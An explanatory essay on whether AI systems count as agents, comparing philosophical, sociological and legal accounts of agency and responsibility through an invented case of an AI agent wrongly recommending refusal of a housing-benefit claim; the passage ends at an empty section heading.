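# Does agency require being human? Goal-directed influence, AI systems in institutions, and who is responsible

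## What is being asked, and what do the words mean?

Agency is the capacity to act, not merely to cause things to happen. Philosophers have mostly studied it in humans, but they also debate whether animals, companies and states have it. The question has become practical because firms and public offices now use artificial intelligence (AI) systems to screen job applicants, assess loans and decide on benefits. Some scholars of law and policy conclude that certain AI systems are already actors in society and that governments should treat them as such. Critics reply that a program can change what an institution decides without performing any action, and that calling machines actors gives the people who build and use them an excuse.

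### A wrongly refused claim

Much of this disagreement comes from confusing different questions. In an invented case that helps separate them, a city benefits office uses an AI agent to handle claims for housing support. "AI agent" is an engineering term for an AI system that takes several steps toward a task, using tools such as databases and email, with little supervision. This one checks each new claim against the office's records, writes to claimants for missing documents, and recommends paying or refusing the claim. The office's manager set it up to get claims closed within fourteen days. A clerk reviews the recommendations and signs the decisions.

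One claimant works in a small café that does not issue payslips. The AI agent writes to ask her for three months of payslips, and she instead sends a letter from her employer stating her wages, which the office's rules allow. The AI agent records the payslips as missing, sends one reminder, and on the fourteenth day recommends refusal for lack of evidence. The clerk, who has sixty files to get through that afternoon, reads a one-paragraph summary that leaves out the employer's letter, and signs. The claimant does not get the money she was entitled to and falls two months behind with her rent.

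Five questions arise about the AI agent:

- Did it influence the refusal?
- Did it act, or was it only one of the causes?
- Is it morally responsible for what happened to the claimant?
- Can the law treat it as a person, with rights or duties of its own?
- Should it have a recognised role in the office's decisions?

An answer to one of these questions does not settle the next. A burst pipe that ruins the office's files influences the office's decisions without acting. A toddler who hides a parent's keys acts, but no reasonable person blames the toddler. The law treats a newborn as a person, though a newborn does not sign contracts or sit on committees. An advisory panel can have a formal say in how the office interprets its rules without being a legal person.

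### Influence, agency and the label "agent"

To influence a decision is to make a difference to it, whether or not the influence serves a goal. Many things can influence a decision in this sense. The fourteen-day limit, the layout of the summary and the café's way of paying its staff all influenced the refusal.

People sometimes call all of this agency. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* says that, in a very broad sense, things act on each other wherever they enter into causal relationships, so agents are virtually everywhere. Philosophers usually mean something narrower, the performance of intentional actions, and whether the AI agent acted is an interesting question only in some narrower sense. In that sense the clerk acted and the layout of the summary did not, and the dispute is over which of the two the AI agent resembles.

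The benefits system's engineering label does not settle whether it is an agent. *Comparative Perspectives on Agency* (Facal, 2026) reports on a symposium where the philosopher Hugo Cossette-Lefebvre compared how computer scientists and philosophers use the word "agent". Computer scientists typically call a system an agent when it performs goal-directed tasks with external tools and up-to-date information. In philosophy, he suggested, an agent pursues ends of its own. The benefits system easily meets the first definition, but its goal of closing files in fourteen days came from the manager.

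Ordinary verbs cause the same trouble, since it is hard to describe the case without writing that the system "decides" or "recommends". *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) puts an asterisk after the word whenever the subject is a machine, as in "an AI system makes decisions\*", to remind readers that the word alone is not evidence of agency.

### Two accounts of agency

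The standard account, which grew from the work of the philosophers Elizabeth Anscombe and Donald Davidson, ties agency to intentional action. On the now-dominant causal version, a being acts when mental states such as beliefs, desires and intentions cause its behaviour in the right way. The clerk signs because he wants to clear the file and believes that the claim lacks evidence, so the signing is his action. Depriving the claimant of her rent money is also something he does, though unintentionally, because he does it by signing.

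The words "in the right way" exclude accidents. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells Davidson's example of a climber who wants to be rid of the man hanging on his rope. The thought unnerves him so badly that his grip loosens. His desire caused the movement, but he did not let go of the rope intentionally.

On a functional account, an agent is anything that represents its situation, pursues goals and adjusts its behaviour as circumstances change. It can be made of anything, and on most versions it doesn't need an inner life. *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (Floridi and Sanders, 2004) gives an influential version with somewhat different criteria: interactivity, autonomy and adaptability. Floridi has since separated agency further from thought. Moritz College of Law's *Artificial Intelligence is Not Intelligent*, a notice for one of his talks, describes AI systems as acting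 effectively without understanding, intention or genuine reasoning.

*A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (Fourie, 2026) presents the functional view as a rejection of the assumption that agency is fundamentally human. Its supporters do see it that way, but the standard account does not mention human beings either. It requires beliefs, desires and intentions that cause behaviour, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes as having "the right functional organization". Davidson did hold that only humans have the relevant attitudes, because having them requires competence in a language. That requirement may or may not exclude a system that writes letters to claimants.

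Much therefore depends on when it is correct to credit something with beliefs and desires. Instrumentalists such as Daniel Dennett say it is correct when doing so yields successful predictions. If "it wants the file closed by day fourteen" reliably predicts what the benefits system will do next, they have no obvious reason not to call it an intentional agent. Realists hold that the system must also really contain internal states that represent the world and its goals, and that good predictions from outside do not establish this. An instrumentalist and a realist can therefore both accept the standard account and still disagree about the benefits system.

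### Moral and legal terms

A moral agent is a being that can act rightly or wrongly and that others can appropriately hold morally responsible. A moral patient is a being whose interests count morally for their own sake. Most adults are both, while an infant is a patient but not yet an agent. Someone could wrong the benefits system, for instance by deleting it, only if it were a moral patient. Knowing whether it is one would not show whether it wronged the claimant.

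The literature does not use "moral agent" consistently. Floridi and Sanders apply it to anything that can perform actions "for good or evil", and they say explicitly that such an agent may lack free will, mental states and responsibility. In their usage, the benefits system might be a moral agent that nobody can sensibly blame, which is close to a contradiction in the stricter usage. Two authors can therefore agree on every fact about the case and still disagree about whether it involves an artificial moral agent, only because they use the term differently. Fourie makes the related complaint that much of the writing on AI equates agency as such with moral agency, so that an argument against moral agency is mistaken for an argument against any agency at all.

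A legal person is anything the law treats as a holder of rights or duties. Companies are legal persons, and some legal systems have given the status to rivers. *Precautionary Governance of Autonomous AI* (2026) points out that rivers have this status because it is useful for governing, not because anyone believes they are conscious. Legal agency is the further capacity to create rights and duties through one's own acts. Fourie illustrates the difference with children, who hold rights from birth but generally cannot enter into contracts. Companies do make contracts, but only because human beings sign for them. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) builds on this contrast between beings that are persons in their own right and those that are persons "only through the will and agency of others".

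In the benefits office, the clerk's signature changes the claimant's legal position, even if he gives it little thought, because the office has given him the power to decide. The AI agent's recommendation has no legal effect until he signs.

### Four senses of responsibility

"Who is responsible for the refusal?" can also mean more than one thing. Porter and colleagues distinguish several meanings of "Actor A is responsible for Occurrence O", following a classification by the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart. The four that matter most for the benefits office are causal responsibility, moral responsibility, accountability and liability.

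Causal responsibility means being a cause of the outcome, though not necessarily the only or main one. Porter and colleagues suggest a test from legal theory, under which a cause is a necessary element of a set of conditions sufficient for the outcome. The AI agent's recommendation, the clerk's power to sign, and his habit of trusting the summary were together enough to produce the refusal. Without the recommendation, the other two conditions would not have been enough, so the recommendation was a cause. The clerk's signature was also a cause by the same test.

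In the scheme of Porter and colleagues, an actor is morally responsible for an outcome only if they caused it, could in practice have chosen otherwise, and were in a position to foresee the consequences. The clerk is morally responsible for the refusal if he could realistically have opened the file and could have foreseen that a short summary might leave out evidence. He had sixty files to handle in an afternoon, so whether he could realistically have opened this one is open to argument. To be blamed, he must also have fallen short of some duty or standard of care.

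Accountability is a relationship between an actor and somebody entitled to an explanation. Bovens (2007), in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability*, defines it by three features: the actor has an obligation to explain and justify its conduct to a forum, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The office is accountable for the refusal if an appeals tribunal can make it explain the decision, probe the explanation and order it to pay. Publishing the AI agent's activity log would not be enough, because openness to the world at large does not guarantee that any particular body will examine the log and judge. (Some philosophers, Porter and colleagues among them, also use "moral accountability" for deserving blame. Bovens's sense is institutional, and it applies to good conduct as well as bad.)

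Liability is the legal duty to pay or undergo punishment for harm, and it can fall on someone who was not at fault. If the clerk was negligent, the office may have to compensate the claimant because it employs him, even though the manager never saw her file. This is called vicarious liability. Porter and colleagues list being a cause among the necessary conditions of liability, whereas *What's my role?* (2024), a study of AI in safety-critical systems, notes that an actor can be vicariously responsible "without causal contribution". The two claims are compatible if someone must have caused the harm, but not necessarily the liable party. Porter and colleagues mention vicarious liability but leave it out of their formal conditions.

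Hart's classification also includes role-responsibility, meaning the tasks and duties that come with a position. For example, the clerk's job was to review recommendations. Porter and colleagues accept that an AI system can also have tasks, but they think it cannot have duties.

### The argument for giving AI systems a part

Participation means having a recognised role in an institution's decisions, which can be anything from giving advice to voting or holding office. Bovens keeps it separate from accountability because participants contribute before a decision and accountable actors answer for it afterwards. A case for the participation of AI systems can start from the functional account of agency and go as follows:

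1. Agency is functional: whatever represents its situation, pursues goals and adjusts its behaviour accordingly is an agent.
2. Some AI systems that institutions use do these things.
3. Whatever pursues goals inside an institution, and so influences what it decides, is an actor there.
4. Institutions should recognise such actors, or include them in their decisions.

It follows that institutions should recognise some AI systems as actors, or include them.

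Floridi and Sanders supply a version of the argument's first premise. Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet (2026) supply something close to the last two in *The Digital Gorilla*, which proposes treating a subset of AI systems as a fourth "societal actor" beside people, the state and enterprises. They call this a functional claim and deny that it makes AI systems persons or moral agents. Their precedent is companies and states, which came to be treated as actors because others had to negotiate with them, regulate them and hold them to account, not because anyone had discovered a soul in them. Their examples include automated systems that approve or deny social services.

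Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues' test for an actor has three parts: others must orient their behaviour around its operations, must treat its outputs as decisions or actions that call for a response, and must be unable to bypass or override it easily. The benefits system plausibly passes. The claimant has to answer its letters, the clerk treats its recommendation as if it were a decision, and neither can easily bypass it. The test doesn't require goals, and Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues expressly set aside whether AI systems "truly" have agency, so they reach something like the third premise without needing the first.

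"Recognise or include" also covers a wide range of proposals. Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues want checks and balances among the four actors, in which recognising AI systems is partly a way to limit their power. Someone else might accept the same four premises and conclude that the benefits system should have a vote on the office's rules.

Each step can fail separately. Someone who thinks that only living things act will reject the first premise, whatever AI systems do. Someone else may accept it but doubt the second, arguing that the benefits system only follows a fixed routine and would not find another way to close a file if the usual one were blocked. The third premise can fail even if the first two hold. A guard dog pursues goals at the office, but it is at least odd to call the dog an actor in the office. The fourth step can fail too. A gang that files false claims is an actor the office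 must reckon with, but nobody infers that the gang deserves a say in the office's decisions.

The conclusion could be true even if the argument for it fails. Rivers became legal persons without anyone showing that a river pursues goals, and a legislature could give AI systems some recognised status for equally practical reasons.

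## Can something influence an institution without being an agent?

Yes, and most offices have many examples. If a benefits form has room for only one employer, some people with two part-time jobs will leave one out and receive the wrong amount. A deadline in the middle of the school holidays will reduce the number of claims from parents. An eligibility rule that counts the last three months of income may admit a fruit picker in March and exclude her in September. If a housing formula gives four points for overcrowding instead of three, an overcrowded family may move years up the waiting list. The form, deadline, rule and formula have no goals, and the people who chose them often didn't notice these effects.

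Evidence that AI systems change decisions is therefore easy to find. One school of sociology calls anything that makes a difference an actor, so it is a good place to check whether such evidence also shows that AI systems are agents.

### Doors, road humps and scallops

Bruno Latour, Michel Callon and John Law founded actor-network theory. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2016) calls it a "flat ontology" that puts humans, nonhumans, concepts and fictional characters on the same footing. Its basic term is "actant", which means whatever makes a difference in a network of people and things. The term comes from the study of stories, where a storm can move the plot along as well as a knight can.

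Latour (1992), in *Where Are the Missing Masses?*, begins with a research centre in Paris where people kept leaving the door open in winter. The centre could try to train every visitor to close it, or it could pay a porter, who would use up the money for books and might still wander off. It could also fit a spring. A strong spring shuts the door but hits visitors in the face if they follow someone too closely, so people who know the building learn to keep their distance. A hydraulic closer does the porter's job more gently than a spring, but it takes its energy from whoever pushes the door, which keeps some people out. Latour notes that his small nephews and his grandmother could not get through one unaided.

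Latour recommends working out what a thing contributes by imagining it gone and asking what others would have to do instead. Without hinges, anyone entering a building would have to knock a hole in the wall and then brick it up again. Hinges and human doorkeepers both pass this test of influence, which is close to the test for a cause that Porter and colleagues take from legal theory.

Latour's road hump is the last in a series of ways to slow traffic. On a French motorway he braked for a man in a yellow suit waving a red flag, then saw that it was a machine. Engineers could replace the machine with a flag alone, a sign, or a hump, which the French call a policeman lying down. A driver can ignore the sign, but anyone who takes the hump at speed will wreck the suspension. Latour also cites a 1988 newspaper story about cardboard police officers beside Danish roads, which reportedly cut speeding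 by a third.

Callon (1986), in *Some elements of a sociology of translation*, applies the same approach to living things. In the 1970s the scallop stock in St Brieuc Bay, in Brittany, was shrinking. Three marine biologists wanted to try a Japanese method in which larvae attach to nets and grow there, safe from predators, until they are big enough to return to the seabed. The plan needed the larvae to attach, other scientists to accept the results, and the fishermen to leave the young scallops alone. Callon describes all three groups in the same terms, a rule he calls generalised symmetry. The biologists "negotiate" with the larvae over the depth and material of the nets, and with their colleagues over how many attached larvae would count as proof. At first everyone cooperates, but in the following years the nets stay empty, and one Christmas Eve the fishermen dredge up the protected scallops.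 Callon describes both the larvae and the fishermen as turning against the researchers.

### What the common vocabulary gains and loses

Latour's and Callon's method helps investigators notice nonhuman influences. A historian who looked only at the biologists' prestige and the fishermen's income would miss how much the project depended on whether this species attaches to nets. Someone investigating the refused housing claim by asking who wanted what would interview the manager and the clerk, but might never look at the layout of the summary. With Latour's and Callon's method, the investigator would consider the layout from the start, and could begin before anyone has settled whether the AI agent has beliefs.

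This use of "act" loses the distinction between pursuing an outcome and causing it. Callon is open about this. In one note, he warns readers against seeing human qualities in the scallops. He cares how the others involved define the scallops' behaviour, not whether it comes from their genes or from a divine plan. "They therefore act," he concludes. In another note, he denies attributing motives to the sea currents that spoiled the experiment.

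But unlike the larvae, the fishermen wanted the scallops, and some of them would probably have looked for a way around a better barrier. The larvae, as the biologists described them, sank until they met an obstacle and attached themselves to it. This difference matters for restocking the bay, because the biologists could argue with the fishermen but could respond to the larvae only by moving the nets.

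A defender of the approach can reply that researchers shouldn't draw this line before they investigate, because a supposed schemer may turn out to have been following a routine. This seems worth taking seriously as advice on method, and Latour (1999) describes the approach as more a method than an alternative social theory. He lists "actor" among the words in its name that do not work, and says his earlier definition of an actant has "no relation whatsoever" to the contrast sociologists draw between an actor and mere behaviour. So anyone who cites actor-network theory to show that machines are agents in the philosophers' sense is relying on a word that the theory uses differently.

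Latour himself sometimes goes beyond method. In *A Collective of Humans and Nonhumans* he considers an angry man who picks up a gun. The man may only have wanted to hurt someone, but with the gun in his hand he wants to kill. Latour concludes that action belongs to "an association of actants" and that the actants must share responsibility for it. The gun plausibly changes what the man does, and even what he wants. But it doesn't follow that the two share responsibility, at least if responsibility includes having to answer for the killing, which a gun can't do. It is also unclear where the association ends, because the man and the gun belong to a larger network that includes the shop, the manufacturer and the legislature. Saying that the network acted becomes less informative as the network widens.

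### Agency as a status that people confer

Timaite and Castelle (2025), in *Agents without Agency*, agree with Latour that agency is not a property inside an individual system. But they object that actor-network theory leaves the categories "human" and "nonhuman" largely unexamined, and that crediting things with agency can draw attention away from the people who hold power over them. Drawing on sociology and anthropology, they argue instead that agency is a status people attribute to one another, and sometimes to other things, when they hold them to account. On this view, researchers should study when people start treating something as an agent.

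Some of their evidence comes from grammar. Some languages mark "the boy" differently in "the boy threw the rock" and "the boy fell". In Samoan, these markers can sometimes give an anthropologist clues about whom speakers regard as an agent. They also cite an experiment in which some people who had talked to a chatbot attributed agency to it and others did not.

Timaite and Castelle compared six definitions of an "agent" from AI research in the 1990s, using a framework from the anthropologists Nick Enfield and Paul Kockelman. Half of the framework concerns flexibility, meaning whether something controls its behaviour, designs that behaviour to accomplish something and anticipates how others will react. The other half concerns accountability, meaning whether others praise or blame it, recognise its right to act and hold it to obligations. All six definitions included control and the design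 of behaviour. Only Cristiano Castelfranchi's included any element of accountability, which was an obligation such as returning a favour.

This is good evidence that AI researchers left out something that matters when people deal with one another, but weaker evidence that agency consists in being treated as an agent. People also disagree about whether a stranger is lying, but that doesn't make lying a matter of attribution. The flexibility half of the framework also seems to list capacities that something has or lacks regardless of who is watching. Timaite and Castelle can reply that a person and a machine may share these capacities, as they do in a self-driving car with someone behind the wheel, and that without accountability they do not amount to agency. That reply makes accountability part of the definition, which seems too strong. A castaway who builds a raft on an empty island surely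 acts, though nobody is there to praise him or ask for his reasons.

If the benefits office's staff began blaming the AI agent for wrong refusals and demanding explanations from it, then on the relational account it would move towards being an agent, at least for them, even if it handled claims exactly as before. Timaite and Castelle accept this sort of result, writing that language models are agents for those safety researchers who already treat them as capable of scheming. But they doubt that most people treat AI systems this way, and ask whether anyone would give one a gift and expect something in return. So even on an account that bases agency on social relations, an AI system can change many decisions and still not be an agent.

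### Algorithms as rules

An influential algorithm can also be described as part of the rules. In *Governing AI Agents with Democratic ‘Algorithmic Institutions’*, Almeida, Filgueiras and Mendonça (2026) argue that algorithms are institutions. By "institution" they mean a structure within which people deal with one another, like the law of marriage or the rules of an auction, rather than an organisation with staff and a building. In their view, algorithms qualify because their rules structure how people interact, shape what things mean to them and affect who gets which resources.

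The benefits office's software plausibly contains rules of this kind. If it marks every file without payslips as incomplete, then that file is incomplete for the office's purposes, whatever else the claimant has sent. The claimant and the clerk both act under this rule, even if neither has heard of it. An algorithm can therefore have more influence than any single official without pursuing a goal, just as the rules of an auction affect every bid without pursuing a sale.

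Almeida and his co-authors think AI agents strain this framework because they increasingly work as both institutions and actors. The AI agent in the benefits office helps determine what counts as a missing document, and it also writes to the claimant to ask for one. Almeida and colleagues deny that they are anthropomorphising such systems. They call the systems' autonomy "operational", meaning that people define the purpose and the system carries out the tasks without further intervention. They also want people to record the objectives they give these systems, so that responsibility stays traceable to human beings. But their article is a short opinion piece, and it gives no criterion for when a system has become an actor as well as a set of rules.

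### Changing the circumstances

Part of this question is whether the influence is goal-directed. A rough test is to pick an outcome, change the circumstances so that the usual behaviour would no longer produce it, and see whether the behaviour shifts so that the outcome still comes about. Formal versions exist, but this informal one is enough for simple cases.

A road hump slows traffic outside a school, but it fails the test for agency. If drivers switch to cars with softer suspension or start using a parallel street, the hump does not change in response. Residents may complain and the council may build a second hump, but then the council has adjusted its behaviour.

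A fixed scoring rule is a slightly harder case, because its output does change with circumstances. Suppose a housing office gives five points for a formal eviction notice, so that the families in most urgent need come first. Then local landlords start evicting people by text message, which doesn't count as a formal notice. Families who are about to lose their homes now get no points for it and drop down the list. The rule still responds to what is on the form and adds up the points correctly, but it doesn't adjust to keep the most urgent families at the top. It fails the test because the test requires responding to circumstances in a way that preserves the outcome.

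Suppose a human dispatcher is trying to get an ambulance to a man with chest pains. If a bridge is closed, she sends the crew another way. If the ambulance breaks down, she sends a second one, and if the radio fails, she uses her phone. She may never have faced this combination of problems before. When the man's wife rings to say that a neighbour has already driven him to hospital, the dispatcher calls the ambulance back. She adapts to the obstacles and stops once continuing would serve no purpose, which is good evidence that she was pursuing the outcome.

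There are many degrees between the hump and the dispatcher. Latour suggests that engineers could have made the mechanical flagman wave faster whenever cars failed to slow down. That machine would pass the test for one kind of change, but it would keep waving even if fog hid the flag.

The test also depends on which outcome the tester chooses and what the tester counts as part of the system. The tester has to fix the outcome in advance, because nearly any behaviour preserves something, even if, like the hump, it only preserves its own position. The AI agent in the benefits office might work around obstacles to "the claim is closed by day fourteen" but not to "the claimant gets what she is entitled to". Cardboard police officers adjust nothing, but the Danish police planned to swap in real officers from time to time, so the police force together with its cardboard would do much better on the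 test than the cardboard alone. The scoring rule would also do better if the tester included the committee that revises it each year.

Passing would not settle whether the AI agent has beliefs or desires, or whether the goal is in any sense its own. But influence doesn't establish even goal-directedness, as the hump and the scoring rule show. This doesn't affect the case for AI as a fourth societal actor, which sets agency aside. But counting the decisions the benefits system has changed can't show that it is an agent, since the fourteen-day limit may have changed just as many.

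## What must a system do to count as an agent on a functional account?

Functional accounts of agency all require more than influence, but they differ widely in how much more. Some count a thermostat as a very simple agent, while others exclude it. On the least demanding account, a system is an agent if people predict it better by crediting it with beliefs and desires. Others require the system to change without prompting and to learn from experience. Much recent work describes how much of each capacity a system has instead of trying to find a minimum.

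### Beliefs and desires as a way of predicting

Dennett held that a system has beliefs and desires if attributing them to it successfully predicts its behavior. He distinguished three ways of predicting what something will do. With enough time and a wiring diagram, an engineer could predict a chess program's next move from the physics of its chips. A programmer could predict it from the program's design, assuming that every part works as intended. The program's opponent can do neither during a timed game, so she reasons that the program wants to win, sees her knight attacking its queen, and will therefore move the queen.

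Dennett called the opponent's method the intentional stance. Someone who uses it works out which beliefs a system ought to have, given what it can detect, and which desires it ought to have, given its purpose. They then predict that the system will act rationally on those beliefs and desires.

The method is only useful, though, if it helps people predict something they couldn't predict as easily without it. Dennett pointed out that anyone can say a lectern wants to stay where it is. The prediction comes true, but it adds nothing to what people already know about heavy furniture. A thermostat is a less clear case. Saying that it believes the room is at 17 degrees and wants it at 19 correctly predicts that the heating will come on, but people could predict the same from the instruction leaflet, which takes about as many words. Dennett accepted the thermostat as a limiting case, and he denied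 that real belief begins at any particular point between thermostats and people.

The AI agent in the benefits office is a similar case, because "it runs a fourteen-day routine" and "it wants the file closed by day fourteen" predict mostly the same behavior. They predict different behavior only when something happens that the routine doesn't cover. If the email system failed on day twelve, for instance, only the second description would lead us to expect the AI agent to find another way to reach the claimant.

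### States, rules and levels of abstraction

*On the Morality of Artificial Agents* avoids talk of beliefs and desires altogether. Floridi and Sanders think that the very broad sense of "agent", in which a man called Jan and an earthquake are equally agents, is too broad. They therefore add their three criteria, and they state them for a "transition system", which is a set of states together with rules for moving from one state to another. Suppose a system is in state *s*, it receives input *i*, and its rule *T* gives the next state, *T(s, i)*. Then the system is

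- **interactive** if it and its environment can act on each other, so that inputs change its state and its outputs change its surroundings;
- **autonomous** if it can also change state without directly responding to an input, so that *T(s, no input)* is sometimes different from *s*;
- **adaptable** if its interactions can change the rule *T* itself.

An ordinary hospital thermostat is interactive, because it reads the temperature and switches the heater. But it changes only in response to a reading, and always by the same rule, so it isn't an agent. Floridi and Sanders imagine a futuristic thermostat that can also regulate its own operating criteria, which they count as an agent.

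"Adaptable" here means able to learn, which is different from being able to get around obstacles. The ambulance dispatcher who got around the closed bridge may have been applying a rule she had followed for twenty years. Figà-Talamanca's *From AI to Octopi and Back* illustrates the criterion with a self-driving car that changes its route when it receives news of an obstacle. Strictly, the car is only applying an old rule to new information, unless the obstacle also changes how it chooses routes afterwards.

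Floridi and Sanders's criteria don't mention goals. *Exploring Agentic Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2025) points out this omission, since people typically design artificial systems to fulfil specific objectives. Floridi and Sanders had already replied that anyone could add a goal condition, but that artificial systems would meet it, so it would not separate them from human agents. They also want criteria that help to analyse groups and organisations. This is a reasonable defence, but the argument that institutions should recognise AI systems concerns things that pursue goals inside an institution. Supporters of that argument who use this definition have to add goals separately, as the philosopher Christian List does by requiring an intentional agent to have states that motivate it.

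Floridi and Sanders apply their criteria only at a chosen "level of abstraction", which is a finite, non-empty set of observables. An observable is a variable with a fixed range of possible values and a statement of the feature it represents. Floridi explains the idea with wine in *Levels of Abstraction and the Turing Test*. A taster records acidity, colour and length, a buyer records price, supplier and quantity, and a cellar manager records serving temperature and decanting time. All three describe the same bottle correctly, but each set of observables would be little use to someone with a different job.

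A system can also look less predictable than it is when an observer leaves out relevant details. Floridi imagines watching chess while seeing only which column each piece is on, not which row. Rooks that move along their column seem to stay still, and whether a move captures a piece seems random. An observer who can also see the rows sees an ordinary game of chess. This matters for agency because "autonomous" and "adaptable" both describe changes that the observed inputs don't explain, and recording more details may explain them.

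### A learner made of matchboxes

Floridi and Sanders illustrate this with a machine that learns to play noughts and crosses. The British AI researcher Donald Michie built it out of matchboxes and coloured beads, and Michie (1963) calls it the Matchbox Educable Noughts And Crosses Engine, or Menace. It has a box for each of the roughly 300 positions it can face, and each bead in a box stands for a legal move. To choose a move, the operator finds the box for the current position and draws a bead at random. After a loss, the operator removes the bead for each move that Menace made in that game. After a draw, the operator replaces each of those beads with two, and after a win, with four.

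Allowing for symmetry, Menace can open in the centre, in a corner or on an edge. If the first box contains two beads for each move, it opens in the centre one time in three. Suppose it opens in the centre and wins. The box now has five centre beads out of nine. Next time it opens on an edge and loses, which leaves five centre beads out of eight. After enough games, Menace stops losing.

Whether Menace is an agent depends on what the observer records:

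- *One game.* The observer sees the board after each turn and the final result. Menace responds to its opponent, and it seems to choose its moves spontaneously, so it is interactive and autonomous. But one game can't reveal any learning, so it isn't adaptable, and it isn't an agent.
- *A tournament.* Over many games, the results show that its way of choosing moves is changing. It now meets all three criteria and counts as an agent.
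- *The whole mechanism.* The observer also sees the beads and the operator's manual. The apparent change of rule turns out to be one fixed rule for adding and removing beads. Menace is no longer adaptable, so it is not an agent after all.

The last step works by moving something from the rule into the state. An observer who can't see the beads has to say that *T* changed. An observer who can see them counts them as part of *s*, and then the same *T* covers every game. (Floridi and Sanders also remark that adaptability may follow from the other two criteria when a system stores its rules in its own visible state. That is hard to square with what they say about the open matchboxes.)

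Floridi and Sanders think most modern software resembles Menace with its boxes closed. Buyers can watch what a program does but can't read its code, so the tournament level is the right one for them, and at that level a program that learns is an agent. Floridi and Sanders call this the commercial view and contrast it with an open-source view, on which the same program only follows rules.

Current AI systems complicate the contrast. A company can publish a language model's billions of numbers without giving anyone a rule to follow by hand. If those numbers count as observables, the model no longer counts as adaptable, even though people who read them may understand it no better than before. The numbers also usually stay fixed while a customer uses the model. The AI agent in the benefits office would therefore have to learn in some other way, for instance by keeping notes on old claims and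 using them to change how it handles new ones. If it has no such way to learn, it fails the criterion even for a claimant who sees only its letters.

### Profiles instead of a threshold

*Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (2023) treats agency as a matter of degree. It lists four characteristics associated with greater agency, especially in combination: the system can reach a goal without detailed instructions, affects the world without a human in between, behaves as though it were designed to achieve a measurable objective, and makes decisions that depend on one another over a long period. *Agency in Humans and AI* (2026) takes a similar view of agents in general. It notes that definitions of agency vary with people's purposes, and suggests thinking in terms of dimensions that can be more or less developed.

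The philosopher Leonard Dung's functional account is an "agency profile" with five dimensions. *Agentic AI, Medical Morality, and the Transformation of the Patient-Physician Relationship* (2026) summarizes them as goal-directedness, autonomy, efficacy, planning and intentionality. Autonomy here means functioning without an outsider's intervention, and intentionality means the ability to act for reasons. Intentionality is the most contested of the five for machines. Some philosophers attribute it to AI systems by giving up the view that acting for reasons requires beliefs and desires. Philosophers who keep that view find it much harder to attribute intentionality to AI systems.

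Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, use four dimensions: autonomy, efficacy, goal complexity and generality. *Nature* published their framework as *Agentic profiles for effective AI governance* in August 2026. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (2026) reports their definition of agents as systems that can perform increasingly complex (goal complexity) and impactful (efficacy) goal-directed actions across multiple domains (generality), with limited external control (autonomy). Each dimension has its own gradations, and a system's position on all four is its agentic profile.

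Kasirzadeh and Gabriel intend the profiles for developers, policymakers and the public, and argue that each dimension raises its own questions for governance. For example, an inspector might test a single-task system fairly thoroughly, but nobody can test a general-purpose system on everything people will ask of it.

A rough profile of three systems, using the dimensions from both frameworks, might look like this:

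| Dimension | Thermostat | Chess program | AI agent in the benefits office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | High: runs unattended for years | High during a game | Medium: handles a claim alone, but a clerk signs |
| Efficacy | Low: warms a room | Very low: moves pieces on a board | High: the clerk usually follows its recommendation |
| Goal complexity | Very low: one temperature | Medium: one goal, with many smaller ones on the way | Medium: several documents, letters and a deadline |
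| Generality | Very low | Very low | Low in this job, though its underlying model may do much more |
| Goal-directedness | Some: heats for longer if a window is open | High, but only on the board | Unclear outside its usual routine |
| Planning | None | High: searches many moves ahead | Some: puts checks and reminders in order |
| Intentionality | Hardly anyone would say so | Disputed | Disputed |

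None of the systems in the table is simply more of an agent than the others. The chess program plans far better than the benefits system, but the benefits system has far more effect on whether people can pay their rent.

The thermostat scores high on autonomy here because Dung uses the word to mean running without anyone's help. Floridi and Sanders deny that a thermostat has any autonomy, because they mean changing without a prompt. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* also counts generating one's own goals as part of autonomy, which nothing in the table clearly does. So a vendor's description of a product as autonomous may be true but have little to do with agency.

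Efficacy is also an odd item on the list. If the city abolished the clerk's signature, the AI agent's autonomy and efficacy would both rise without any change to its software. For a regulator, this is a strength of the framework, because removing the signature would make the system's mistakes more dangerous. But it means that a profile partly describes the office around the system. Efficacy alone is just influence, which earthquakes also have. Someone who holds the standard account could fill in the whole table and still maintain that none of the three systems acts.

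### Should agency define AI?

Floridi would go further and make agency the central idea in the definition of AI. He and the philosopher Sven Nyholm take different sides on this in a pair of chapters published in 2026. Nyholm, Kasirzadeh and Zerilli summarise both positions in their introduction to *Contemporary Debates in the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*. They describe Floridi's view as being that AI introduces a new type of agency that involves nothing comparable to humanlike intelligence. A lecture notice from Moritz College of Law presents this view as a way out of the debate over whether AI "really" thinks. Floridi thinks it is better to ask what kind of agents these systems are.

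Nyholm considers it an open question whether AI systems are agents of any philosophically interesting kind, and he wants to define AI in other terms so that the question stays open. In the talk abstract *Russell and Floridi on Artificial Intelligence and Agency*, he compares Floridi with the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who also defines AI through agency. Nyholm thinks their views combine in interesting ways, but he still concludes that AI should be defined in other terms. The introduction he co-wrote describes a common alternative, on which a technology has artificial intelligence if it can perform tasks that people use intelligence to perform, such as driving or diagnosing an illness. This definition doesn't specify how the technology performs these tasks, or whether performing them amounts to acting.

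Nyholm's caution seems right, at least where something practical depends on the answer. If "AI" means artificial agency, then "some AI systems are agents" is true by definition, and the benefits office learns nothing from it about its own system. Computer scientists' definitions of an agent can also require very little. Figà-Talamanca quotes one from a textbook by Russell and Peter Norvig, on which a thing counts as an agent if people can regard it as sensing its surroundings and doing something to them in turn. That would include a thermostat.

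Floridi can reply that a definition should pick out what is new and important about a technology, and that the new thing here is how much these systems get done. But agency by his three criteria never depended on intelligence, since a pile of matchboxes met them in the 1960s. The newer development is that machines now succeed at tasks people thought required intelligence. One can accept this without deciding whether the machines act. It's also debatable how independent of intelligence this success is, since language models learn from what people wrote and usually work on tasks people set.

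### Are the criteria too easy to meet?

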